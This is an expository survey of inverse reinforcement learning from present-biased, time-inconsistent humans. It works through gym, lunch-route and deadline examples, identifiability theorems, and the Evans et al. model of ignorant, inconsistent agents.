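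If the task is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, *backward induction* finds a sophisticated policy. It starts with the last choice, where there are no later selves to predict, then moves back one step at a time, treating the later choices as settled. In the gym example, the agent will go home from the door, so buying is pointless. Skalse and Abate use the same reasoning to prove that every task of this kind has a sophisticated policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

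Sophisticated agents can respond to rewards in ways that no consistent agent would. Suppose the gym starts to charge 2 to anyone who leaves without exercising. At the door, the sophisticated agent will now exercise, because −1 is better than −2. It foresees this, so it buys a membership. A new charge would never make a consistent agent keener to join. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of tasks to prove that a sophisticated agent's behaviour can differ from that of every agent that carries out its best initial plan, whatever discount function that agent has. A learner therefore can't always reproduce sophisticated behaviour by choosing a different discount function, and has to model the game instead.

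The game can have more than one solution. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent with hyperbolic weights can stop immediately for 1/2 or continue. If it continues, it can take 1 at the next step or 2 at the step after that. When it reaches this second choice, it is indifferent, because 2 delayed by one step is worth 1. But its earlier self prefers the 2, which is worth 2/3 from the start, to the 1, which is worth 1/2.

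One sophisticated policy is to stop immediately, because the later self would take the 1, so continuing would be no better than stopping. Another is to continue and wait for the 2. But an agent that mixes these policies half and half is not sophisticated. If its later self waits half the time, continuing is worth 7/12 on average, more than the 1/2 from stopping, so it should never stop at the start.

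When a sophisticated agent's later self is indifferent between actions, the way it breaks the tie can change what an earlier self does. This doesn't happen with an exponential discounter, because its earlier selves are indifferent too. Skalse and Abate assume that the agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability, which uniquely determines its behavior in any task with a fixed maximum length. This assumption is made for convenience, with no evidence that people behave this way.

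Exact ties may be rare, but near a tie, a small change in reward can make the value of continuing jump. If the reward of 2 were 2.01, the later self would wait and continuing would be worth 0.67. If it were 1.99, the later self would take the reward of 1 and continuing would be worth 0.5. Such a jump can mislead the many learning algorithms that adjust the reward in small steps and check whether the fit improves.

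### When there is no last step

Backward induction cannot start in a task with no last step, and time-inconsistent agents can behave very badly in such tasks. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward once, at any time. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. A naive agent always plans to collect at the next step, because the reward will be larger, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

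A sophisticated version of this agent does collect, but its planning problem has exactly two solutions. The current self prefers to wait if the next self will collect, but has to collect now if the next self will wait, because rewards beyond the next step count for nothing. The selves therefore alternate, and the agent collects either 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the better solution, since it moves first. They also see the lack of a unique solution as a reason to build agents with consistent preferences, but someone modelling people does not have that option.

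In some tasks, a sophisticated agent has no fixed choice that it would stick to. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent keeps returning to the same point. On each visit, it can take a treat worth 1 and come back two steps later, or leave for a reward of 100 that is 29 steps away and worth 3.33 after discounting. After each treat, there is a 1% chance that the task ends. If the agent expects to take the treat every time, staying is worth 3.01, so it would rather leave. If it expects to leave on the next visit, taking one treat first is worth about 4.1 in total, so it would rather stay.

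An agent that always follows the same rule in the same state has to randomise here, leaving on just over 1% of visits. Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy for this task is random, but their proof does not account for agents that count their visits. Leaving on every 34th visit, for example, is a sophisticated policy that is not random. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that, under mild conditions, a non-random solution exists if choices can depend on everything that has happened so far.

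A learner therefore has two possible explanations for varied choices. A softmax learner treats them as mistakes, which is reasonable if the demonstrator is an exponential discounter, because such an agent never needs to randomise, as Bayraktar and colleagues note. But a sophisticated agent may vary its choices because it would reconsider and abandon any fixed choice.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of discount functions, there is a solution that depends only on the current state, if the agent may randomise. Their proof uses *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus of size λ for random choices, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. With the bonus, each self's best response to its later selves is a softmax with α = 1/λ. This response changes smoothly with the agent's predictions, whereas an ordinary best response would jump from one action to another. The smoothness guarantees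 that some policy is a best response to itself. As λ shrinks to zero, these policies approach a solution of the original task.

The result applies to tasks with finitely many states and a continuous range of actions. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends it to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. Both papers require the discount weights to have a finite sum, which excludes the plain hyperbolic curve 1/(1+kt). Raising that curve to a power slightly above 1, as Lattimore and Hutter suggest, gives it a finite sum and changes its shape very little.

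Cao and Wang study *policy iteration* as a way to find a solution. The method starts with an estimate of the value of the future, computes the softmax response, recalculates the value of the future under that response, and repeats. They prove that it converges quickly to a unique solution if the agent discounts steeply enough. The steepness required depends on λ. A smaller bonus brings the solution closer to the original task but makes convergence harder to guarantee.

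With weaker discounting, policy iteration can fail even in a very small task. Cao and Wang describe an agent that loses 2 per step while it remains in a bad state. It can choose to lose up to 4 more to raise its chance of escape, and losing the full 4 makes escape certain. The discount function is an average of two exponentials, with factors 0.99 and 0.01. If the agent expects to remain stuck, the future is worth about −51, so losing 4 more to escape immediately is worthwhile. But if it expects to escape at the next step, the future is worth only about −3, and losing 4 more now is not worthwhile. Policy iteration switches between these two answers forever and never reaches the solution that exists, in which the agent escapes about half the time.

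An IRL algorithm has to predict behaviour for every reward function it considers, so it would need to solve a game like this many times. In tasks of fixed length, it can use backward induction. In open-ended tasks, the convergence guarantee covers only demonstrators who discount steeply, so a learner that models a patient but inconsistent person has to check that its predictions have converged before comparing them with the person's behaviour.

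## What does a learner get wrong when it ignores present bias?

A learner that assumes exponential discounting tends to mistake present bias for a preference. In the gym example from the previous section, it infers that a naive person likes paying for memberships, and that a sophisticated person doesn't much want to be fit. Giving the learner the correct discount function allows it to infer the right preferences, but the wrong ones can still fit the behaviour just as well.

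### No single discount factor fits

Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so a reward at delay t has weight 1/(1+t). An exponential discount factor γ can match that weight at any one delay, but each delay requires a different γ.

| Delay | Hyperbolic weight | γ that matches it | Weight if γ = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 | less than a billionth |

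The fitted γ therefore depends on which delays the learner observed. Someone's choices about snacks would make them look much less patient than their choices about a pension.

It also depends on how far away the nearer reward is. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, study simulated people who choose between a nearby distraction, such as television, and a more distant goal, such as physiotherapy. If the distraction is m steps away and the goal is Δ steps further, the γ that reproduces the hyperbolic person's choice for every pair of rewards is

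γ = [(1 + km) ÷ (1 + k(m + Δ))]^(1/Δ)

With k = 1 and one extra step of waiting, this gives 0.50 if the distraction is immediate and 0.97 if it is 30 steps away.

A hyperbolic discount curve is an average of exponential ones. For k = 1, it is the equally weighted average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1. In a crowd of exponential discounters with these values of γ, nearly everyone cares to some degree about a reward tomorrow, but only the most patient still care about one a hundred steps away. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to train programs. In a test with paths of different lengths and k = 0.05, an average of exponential values came close to the hyperbolic value of each path, while a single γ misvalued them.

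The average is exact only if everyone in the crowd follows the same plan. At the gym, the impatient members would leave at the door and the patient ones would exercise. Averaging the values of their separate best plans values buying a membership at 1.76, but the hyperbolic person's best plan is worth only 1.

### What the gym behaviour seems to show

In the gym example, the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit one step later, and 0 for going home, and k is 1. Suppose an exponential learner knows the reward for going home but has to infer the other three.

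The naive agent buys a membership and then goes home without exercising. A learner that assumes the agent is an optimal exponential discounter must conclude that exercise isn't worth the effort. The membership then has no use, so the learner must also conclude that buying it has a reward of zero or more in itself. This holds for any discount factor γ′, so the learner cannot recover the true reward of −1 for buying.

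An assistant that optimized this inferred reward would renew the membership whenever it could and never book a session. The person would lose 1 with each renewal, by their own standards.

The sophisticated agent goes home without buying, which the learner can explain in more ways. If the learner assumes γ′ below about 0.59, the true rewards fit this behavior, because someone that impatient would not want to exercise. If it assumes γ′ = 0.9, they don't fit, and a learner that knows the rewards for buying and exercising would have to infer a benefit of at most 19, when the true benefit is 30.

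With softmax choice and α = 1, a learner can infer more exact values from the choice frequencies. The naive agent buys on 73% of occasions and exercises on 27% of its visits to the door. An exponential learner infers that buying is worth 1 and that exercising, including the later benefit, is worth −1. The sophisticated agent buys on 27% of occasions and exercises on 27% of its visits to the door. The learner correctly infers that buying is worth −1, but with γ′ = 0.9 and a known reward of −16 for exercise, it infers a later benefit of only 16.7.

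Each of these rewards reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, so more data from the same gym would not reveal a problem, but data on new options would. Suppose the gym sells memberships while its exercise room is closed, or sells a membership with a binding commitment to exercise. The table shows how often each person would accept each offer instead of going home, and how often the exponential learner predicts they would with γ′ = 0.9.

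| New option | Naive person | Prediction | Sophisticated person | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership with the exercise room closed | 27% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Membership with a commitment to exercise | 73% | 52% | 73% | 13% |

The learner wrongly predicts that the naive person will keep paying for a gym that nobody can use. It correctly predicts that the sophisticated person won't pay for that gym, but wrongly predicts that they will refuse the commitment, even though nothing else would help them.

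Some errors in a behavioural model do much less harm than ignoring present bias. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses demonstrators who differ from the learner's model but whose behaviour in every environment still fits a single reward close to the true one. A wrong noise level can meet this condition. A person who chooses twice as reliably as the learner assumes behaves, in every environment, like someone whose rewards are all twice as large. Present bias breaks the condition even in the gym example. To explain the naive person's behaviour, the exponential learner must assign buying a reward of 1 when the exercise room is open and −1 when it is closed.

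### Could it just be noise?

A softmax learner can also explain a wasted membership as a mistaken purchase. Suppose the learner is given the fee's value of −1 and assigns exercise a value of −1 at the door. With α = 1, the probability of buying and then leaving is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 20%, so a single wasted membership is not surprising.

Repeated purchases are much harder to explain as noise. Ten in a row would have a probability of about two in a million. The learner can assume more noise by lowering α, but this raises the probability of each purchase to at most 50%, because softmax choice never gives the worse of two options a higher probability than that. The learner therefore can't match the naive agent, which buys 73% of the time.

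The noise explanation also wrongly predicts how people would respond to help. If purchases were slips, an "are you sure?" message should prevent many of them. But a naive person would confirm the purchase, because they fully intend to exercise.

More generally, a noise model treats human errors as random, so it can't represent a tendency to err in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. A noise model can't distinguish a student who wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish later and overestimated it. To correct for the error, a learner needs information about which way people tend to err.

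### The right discount function is not enough

A learner that models present bias correctly may still be unable to work out what would be best for the person in the long run. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove this even for a learner that has unlimited data and knows the exact discount function, whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are.

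Softmax choice depends only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state. Adding 5 to the value of both options at the gym door would not change the probability of choosing either. Two rewards therefore produce the same behaviour exactly when their action values differ, in each state s, by a constant Φ(s) that is the same for every action. For exponential discounters, two such rewards differ by ordinary potential shaping.

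Skalse and Abate define two counterparts. Rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by *naive potential shaping* if

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s) for every state s and action a

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the values that a naive agent would give to its actions. *Sophisticated potential shaping* is the same condition for a sophisticated agent's values. Theorem 5 shows that for any reward and any choice of Φ, there is another reward that differs from it in this way. Theorems 6 and 7 show that the behaviour of a sophisticated or naive softmax agent narrows the reward down to one of these families and no further. Without other information, the learner has one unknown number for every state.

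Ordinary potential shaping has a simple formula, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward for each step. The naive and sophisticated versions have no such formula, because the relative weights of two future rewards change as the agent approaches them. The equivalent reward has to be built backwards from the last step, and the gym shows how this works for a naive agent:

1. After exercising, the agent has only one thing to do, so lowering the benefit from 30 to 18 changes nothing at that point.
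2. At the door, the benefit has weight 1/2. Lowering it by 12 makes exercise worth 6 less, so the reward for exercising has to rise from −16 to −10.
3. At the start, exercise has weight 1/2 and the benefit has weight 1/3. The plan gains 3 and loses 4, so the reward for buying has to rise by 1, from −1 to 0.

A naive agent with rewards of 0, −10 and 18 behaves just like the original one, although its membership is free, so the learner can't determine even the membership fee from the agent's behavior. If the agent were an exponential discounter, the changes at the last two steps would cancel, and the learner would get the fee right.

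Lowering the benefit to 0 gives rewards of 1, −1 and 0. The table compares these with the true rewards and makes a similar comparison for the sophisticated agent. The last column shows the best plan if all three steps count equally.

| Agent | Buying, exercising, benefit | Buys | Exercises at the door | Best long-run plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1, −16, 30 | 73% | 27% | Buy and exercise |
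| Naive | 1, −1, 0 | 73% | 27% | Buy and go home |
| Sophisticated | −1, −16, 30 | 27% | 27% | Buy and exercise |
| Sophisticated | −1, −1, 0 | 27% | 27% | Go home |

Under the true rewards, exercising is worth 13 in total, but under the alternatives it is never the best plan. Someone who wanted to help could not tell from the observed behaviour whether to encourage the person to exercise or leave them alone.

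The rewards 1, −1 and 0 also fit the exponential learner's mistaken account of the naive agent. Learning the right discount function adds the true reward to the candidates but does not rule out the false one.

Even with the discount function held fixed, the person's initial plan is ambiguous. At the start, a naive person with the true rewards plans to exercise after buying, while one with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 already plans to leave. An assistant meant to hold people to their original plans could not determine which plan to enforce.

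### One environment, or nearly all of them

Two more theorems show how general the problem is. Both assume that a person uses one discount function and that someone wants to plan with the learned reward using a different discount function.

Theorem 8 applies if the two discount functions differ at any delay that could arise in a task with the given number of states. There is then some environment in which every reward can be paired with another reward that produces the same behaviour under the person's discount function but different behaviour under the other function.

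The proof uses a task with one meaningful choice. The person can leave immediately, or enter a corridor and collect whatever rewards lie along it. Suppose k = 1, and we add 1 to the reward for leaving and 11 to the reward ten steps down the corridor. The person gives the later reward a weight of 1/11, so both options improve by 1 and the person behaves as before. With γ = 0.9, the corridor improves by 3.8 and leaving by only 1. If leaving was better at γ = 0.9 before the additions, scaling up both additions enough will reverse the ranking.

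A planner could avoid this problem by using γ = 0.79, which matches the hyperbolic weight at ten steps, but the same problem would arise in a corridor with the reward a hundred steps away. No γ matches a hyperbolic curve at every delay, so for any γ there is some corridor where the planner fails.

Theorem 9 extends beyond corridors, which could seem contrived. It covers any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps and in which the person's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end. Nearly every task of interest qualifies. But the theorem requires a stronger condition on discounting, that the two functions differ at a delay of one step.

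The construction adds a reward for entering a state and subtracts a larger one for leaving it. At the gym, we could add 20 to the reward for buying and subtract 40 from both options at the door. The hyperbolic person weights the loss of 40 by 1/2, so the changes cancel and their behaviour stays the same. With γ = 0.9, the loss counts as 36, so the best plan that includes buying falls from 8.9 to −7.1 and going home becomes optimal.

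The one-step condition is easy to meet for present-biased people. A quasi-hyperbolic person weights the next step by βδ. Someone who wanted to remove the present bias from that person's planning would use the long-run factor δ instead. The two weights differ whenever β is below 1.

However, the theorems show only that misleading rewards exist, not that a learner would choose them. Some of these rewards would have to be very large. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.1 gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.909, while exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 gives it 0.900. To reverse a choice between two plans using the construction in Theorem 9, the added reward must be about 100 times the difference between the plans' values. A learner with a rough idea of how large rewards can be might rule that out.

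This defence is much weaker over longer delays. At a hundred steps, the same two discount functions differ by a factor of more than 3,000. In the corridor construction, the addition to the immediate reward then only has to be about as large as the difference between the plans, and the addition at the far end 11 times as large. The risk is therefore greatest when the important consequences are distant, as with health or savings.

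### Where the theorems stop

The results cover tasks with a fixed maximum length, although Skalse and Abate extend some of their supporting proofs to tasks that are certain to end eventually.

They also do not fully characterise the ambiguity for resolute agents. A resolute agent's values depend on time, but the reward function cannot, so some choices of Φ may not correspond to any reward.

Theorem 9 is stated for resolute agents too, but this part seems to be wrong. Suppose a resolute agent sometimes faces a choice at the first step and sometimes at the second. One option brings r more than the other immediately, and z one step later. With k = 1, its choices at the first step reveal r + z/2, and its choices at the second reveal r/2 + z/3. Together these determine both r and z, so in a task with no other meaningful choices, no misleading partner exists. The proof makes the added rewards cancel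 for a choice at the first step, but they do not cancel later. (For an exponential discounter, the second equation would be a multiple of the first and add nothing.)

The theorems also assume that the learner observes only one environment and knows nothing else about the reward. Relaxing either assumption can help a great deal. If the learner knows that exercise is worth −16 and going home is worth 0, the naive agent's behaviour determines the other two rewards. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that shows, for exponential discounters, how combining several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

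Offering a present-biased person a commitment gives the learner a particularly useful second environment. From the person's choices at the door, the learner infers that exercise plus half the benefit is worth −1. If the person accepts the binding membership 73% of the time, the learner can also infer that buying, plus half of exercise and a third of the benefit, is worth 1. The sophisticated agent's reward for buying is already known to be −1, so the learner can solve for the correct rewards, −16 for exercise and 30 for the benefit. An exponential discounter's response to the same offer would reveal nothing new. So although present bias makes the original behaviour harder to interpret, a learner that models it correctly can get more information from some additional observations.

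### What if the assumed shape is wrong?

Skalse and Abate left for later the important case in which a learner assumes one discount function while the person uses another. Their earlier sensitivity results cover errors in the size of γ but not in the shape of the discount curve. Skalse's 2025 thesis develops the theory of misspecification for the most common behavioural models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published equivalent theorems for learners that assume the wrong shape.

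In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) address the inverse problem by trying to recover properties of the discount function instead of assuming it.

In the closest follow-up, Moore and colleagues ask whether a well-chosen γ can stand in for hyperbolic discounting. In their simulations, an AI system decides when to send a nudge that makes a person temporarily more far-sighted. They recommend γ = 1/(1+k), the lowest value their matching formula can give. A system that uses it may send unnecessary nudges, but under their simplifying assumptions it never misses a necessary one.

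In tests on 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states, a system that had to learn how the environment worked earned more reward with the fixed γ than with an approximate hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted their values more accurately but missed more of the nudges they needed. When the system knew how the environment worked, the hyperbolic model performed as well as a system with perfect information.

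The systems compared differed in more than the shape of discounting. Those with a fixed γ assumed that nudges had the largest possible effect, while the hyperbolic model used their true effect. This probably made the fixed-γ systems more likely to intervene, which the scoring favoured because it penalised a missed goal far more than a nudge.

Moore and colleagues suggest asking whether a suitable γ would also be enough for IRL. Their experiments do not test this because the rewards were known and the simulated people did not change their plans. The gym example suggests that it depends on the person. For k = 1, their rule gives γ′ = 0.5. If the agent is sophisticated and the reward of −16 for exercise is known, a learner using this value recovers all the true rewards. If the agent is naive, the learner still infers that buying a membership is rewarding, as it would with any other γ′. Even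 with the right rewards, a model of the sophisticated agent with γ′ = 0.5 predicts that it would accept the commitment to exercise 18% of the time, when it would actually accept 73% of the time.

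## How can preferences be inferred from ignorant and inconsistent agents?

A learner usually has to infer a person's present bias and way of planning from the same behaviour it uses to infer the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that estimates a person's present bias, way of planning and beliefs along with their preferences. It allows for people who are present-biased, misinformed, both or neither.

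One of their examples is a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets smoking. A learner that treats human errors as random noise might predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans had already developed models of this kind in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*. Evans points out that preferences are harder to infer when someone has false beliefs or plans badly, and also when we merely don't know whether they do.

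### One changed line of code

The agent in the model makes softmax choices and discounts hyperbolically. Let d be the number of steps between the present and an action that the agent is imagining. The value of taking action a in state s is

value(s, a, d) = R(s, a) ÷ (1 + kd) + the expected value of (s′, a′, d + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is what the agent expects to do there. When the agent really acts, d is 0.

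The two types of agent differ only in how they predict a′. A naive agent predicts its next choice using delay d + 1, so it assumes it will value the options then as it does now. A sophisticated agent uses delay 0, which is the delay that will apply when it makes the choice. In Evans and colleagues' program, changing a naive agent into a sophisticated one means replacing "delay+1" with "0" in a single line.

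Both types of agent allow for their own random mistakes, unlike the agents in Skalse and Abate's models. In the gym example with α = 1, the naive agent therefore expects to exercise on only 88% of visits, which lowers its rate of buying a membership from 73% to 68%.

As a side effect, the formula makes a naive agent expect its distant choices to be more random than they will be, because discounting shrinks the difference between distant rewards. With k = 1 and α = 1, an agent choosing between rewards of 10 and 0 almost always picks the 10, but from nine steps away it expects to pick the wrong one 27% of the time.

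### A donut shop on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues illustrate the model with a person walking around a small grid of streets to find lunch. The map includes a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The person receives one reward on arriving at a restaurant and another a step later, so a donut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterward.

Suppose the donut shop is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, while the café is worth −10 on arrival and 20 a step later. The donut shop is then worth 0 in total and the café 10. The café is two steps beyond the donut shop, and k is 1.

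| Steps to the donut shop | Steps to the café | Value of donut | Value of café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 10/6 − 10/7 = 0.24 | −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83 | −10/5 + 20/6 = 1.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 | −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.50 |

The person prefers the café until they are one step from the donut shop, and then prefers the donut.

As with the 100 and 110 dollars, an exponential discounter never changes their mind in this way, because the m steps to the donut shop multiply both values by γ^m. They prefer the café at every distance if γ² × (−10 + 20γ) exceeds 10 − 10γ, which holds for γ above about 0.74, and they always prefer the donut if γ is lower.

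In the paper, a naive agent called Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes close to a donut shop and goes in. This is a poor route whatever she wants, because the donut shop's other branch was closer to where she started. A sophisticated agent called Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If her detour puts the café nine steps away, the café is still worth 0.82 to her at the start, compared with 0.24 for the route that ends in a donut.

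Without a detour, Beth would either go straight to the nearer donut shop or, if she liked the café enough, walk past the temptation because she could correctly predict that she would resist it.

### Adding false beliefs

The agent may also be wrong about the world. Evans and colleagues represent its beliefs as a probability for each possible state, such as "the noodle shop is open". The agent chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by these probabilities, again with softmax noise. When it makes an observation, it multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When choosing, it also takes into account that it will learn more on the way.

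Suppose the noodle shop is closed, but the agent may not know it. Whether the agent walks towards the shop then depends on how much it likes noodles and how likely it thinks the shop is to be open. If a wasted trip has a value of zero, an agent that values noodles at 5 and is 90% sure the shop is open has the same reason to go as one that values them at 9 and is 50% sure. If the agent believes the shop is closed, we can't infer from its behaviour whether it likes noodles.

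### Inferring everything together

The learner describes a possible agent by five things: its rewards, its initial beliefs, its discount rate k, its noise level α, and its type, which is naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all. It then uses Bayes' rule:

1. Give every combination of these five things a prior probability. Evans and colleagues use a uniform prior over a limited range for each.
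2. For each combination, compute the agent's policy and the probability that it would have taken the observed actions.
3. Multiply this by the prior, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.

The learner outputs a probability for every possible agent, so it can infer that someone probably prefers the café if they are naive, without determining whether they are.

A simplified version of Alice's walk, with only two choices, shows how the learner compares explanations. Alice first sets out for the café instead of a donut, then enters the donut shop when it is one step away. The two possible explanations are that she is a naive agent with k = 1 and α = 5, or that she chooses at random. The learner is given all the rewards above except the café's later reward, which could be anything from 0 to 40.

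The random agent makes this pair of choices 25% of the time. The naive agent makes it 19% of the time on average, so a single walk slightly favours the random agent. The naive agent's rate is 88% if the later reward is about 18, but if the reward is below about 13, the naive agent probably won't set out for the café, and if it is above about 21, she will probably resist the donut. If Alice does the same thing twice, the probabilities are about 12% for the naive agent and 6% for the random one, so the learner now favours the naive agent.

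The full model reaches a similar conclusion from Alice's single walk. It infers that she is either very noisy or naive, and that if she is naive, she likes the café only a little more than the donut shop. It infers from Beth's detour a balance between her liking for the café and her discount rate. If she didn't like the café much, she would have gone straight for a donut, and if she liked it a lot, she could have walked past the donut shop without giving in.

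In one example, the same agent goes to a donut shop in two episodes and to the café in a third, which is Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though the agent chose it less often. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

The result is still close to even odds. It also depends on the prior, and rises above 0.59 if the learner initially considers very noisy agents less likely. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±0.05 for the result, which is hard to interpret because they describe their calculation as exact.

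### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences to check the model against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks, reasoning that people judge others' preferences well in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen two episodes in which the person seemed to prefer the café, and they knew the person had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

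The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and the assurance that the person was well informed. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. The same three explanations ranked highest for the model and the participants, but false beliefs and ordinary preferences both ranked above time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues explain that naive and sophisticated agents take these walks only if their rewards fall within a narrow range, as in the calculation above. Temptation was therefore the leading explanation only when participants had other evidence for it.

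In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three episodes with two donut choices and said which restaurant the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% named the café, compared with the model's 59%. They give a 95% interval of ±7 percentage points.

That interval appears to be too narrow. With 50 people, the standard error is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 50, or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so it should run from about 40% to 68%. Getting an interval of ±7 points would take about 195 independent answers. Here, 54% is 27 people out of 50, and if everyone had tossed a coin, at least 27 would have chosen the café about a third of the time.

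The comparison between 54% and 59% is also flawed because one is a share of people and the other is a degree of confidence. If every participant had made the same inference as the model and named the restaurant they thought more likely, all would have named the café. The two numbers should match only if people answer at random in proportion to their confidence, or if their assumptions vary in just the right way.

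The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people simply assume someone likes most what they choose most. Under that rule, nearly everyone would have said donuts. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* provides similar evidence. In its third experiment, participants did not expect decision makers to be perfect at getting what they want.

Even perfect agreement with people's judgements would not show that the model's inferences are correct, because people can be wrong about each other and may share a theory of temptation that applies to fewer cases than they think. The restaurants' names may also have influenced participants, who know that donuts are tempting and that people often wish they ate more vegetables, whereas the model's only input is a walk between labelled squares. Repeating the study with two unfamiliar restaurants would show how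 much of the agreement depends on these associations. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Tempted or misinformed?

The second experiment shows how many explanations can fit one walk, and each would call for a different response from an assistant.

| Walk | Explanation | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes to the farther donut shop | She didn't know that the nearer one was open | Tell her about it |
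| | She prefers the farther one | Leave her alone |
| | She gave in on her way to the café | Suggest a route that avoids donuts |
| Beth takes the long way to the café | She thought that the noodle shop was open | Tell her that it is closed |
| | She was avoiding the donut shop | Leave her alone |

Repeated observations can help distinguish ignorance from avoiding temptation. Someone who walks to a noodle shop and finds it closed should take the short route next time, while someone avoiding temptation has a reason to take the long route every day. Telling Alice about the nearer shop is a more direct test, because it should change her route only if she didn't know about the shop.

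*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan (chapters dated 2016 to 2019), makes a similar point about a smoker called Fred. Fred has tried to quit several times, knows the health risks and knows from experience what cravings are like, so it is hard to find a false belief that would explain why he still smokes.

Present bias is also only one way to model a person's internal conflict. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) instead models people as having two decision systems, and shows that a learner that assumes a single rational system can recommend interventions that make people worse off.

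### Deadlines and chocolates

The online book extends the approach to a task with a deadline. A person has ten days to do some work, which lowers their utility by 1. The reward comes one day after the work is done and falls by 0.1 for each day of waiting. The person waits until the last possible day to do the work.

A consistent person who doesn't discount would work on the first day if the reward exceeded the cost, and otherwise would never work. A naive person may put the work off. With k = 2 and a reward of 4, working on the first day is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while planning to work on the second is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. The person waits, and makes the same calculation each morning with a slightly smaller reward. On the last day, waiting is worth nothing and working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, so the person does the work.

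The book compares a learner that assumes consistency with one that also allows for naive discounting. With two days left, the first learner infers with near certainty that the person doesn't care about the task, and assigns a probability of 0.005 to their doing it at the last minute. The second assigns about 0.2. When the person does the work, the first learner reverses its conclusion and infers that the reward is large and that the person is extremely noisy, since they missed a good opportunity day after day. The second learner raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

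Many people would put the chance of a last-minute finish well above 0.2. The second learner gives a lower estimate because it still assigns some probability to consistent people who don't care, and to discounters so impatient that they wouldn't work even on the last day. If the person never does the work, these two types are harder to distinguish from an ordinary procrastinator. Evans and colleagues' conference slides describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and never does. Both kinds of learner infer that the person places little value on helping the friend, though the learner that allows for discounting infers a somewhat higher value.

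The book also considers people who plan only a few steps ahead, and who can therefore seem to have different tastes from their real ones. For example, someone might choose between chocolate and an unknown option that they think has a 30% chance of always being champagne, worth 20, and a 70% chance of always being nothing. If they choose chocolate and this is their only choice, chocolate must be worth at least 0.3 × 20 = 6 to them. If they have ten choices, the unknown option is more attractive because they could keep choosing champagne if they find it, so a consistent planner who sticks to chocolate must value it at 16.2 or more. But a person who looks only one step ahead will choose chocolate even if it is worth just over 6, however many choices remain.

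If a learner assumes that the agent plans well, its estimate of how much the agent likes chocolate rises with the length of the task. The estimate rises less if the learner allows for short-sighted planning, because short-sightedness can also explain why the agent chose chocolate.

### Why the examples are so small

Evans and colleagues approximate each continuous quantity with a grid of values and calculate the probability of every combination. This avoids sampling error, but the computation required grows very quickly with the number of unknowns. Three restaurants with two rewards each, along with k, α and a single belief, make nine unknown numbers. With ten values for each, the learner has to compute how a billion agents of each type would plan. Planning also takes a lot of computation when the agent is uncertain, because it has to consider everything that it might observe. Larger problems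 would need approximate methods, which might miss the narrow range of rewards that makes temptation a good explanation.

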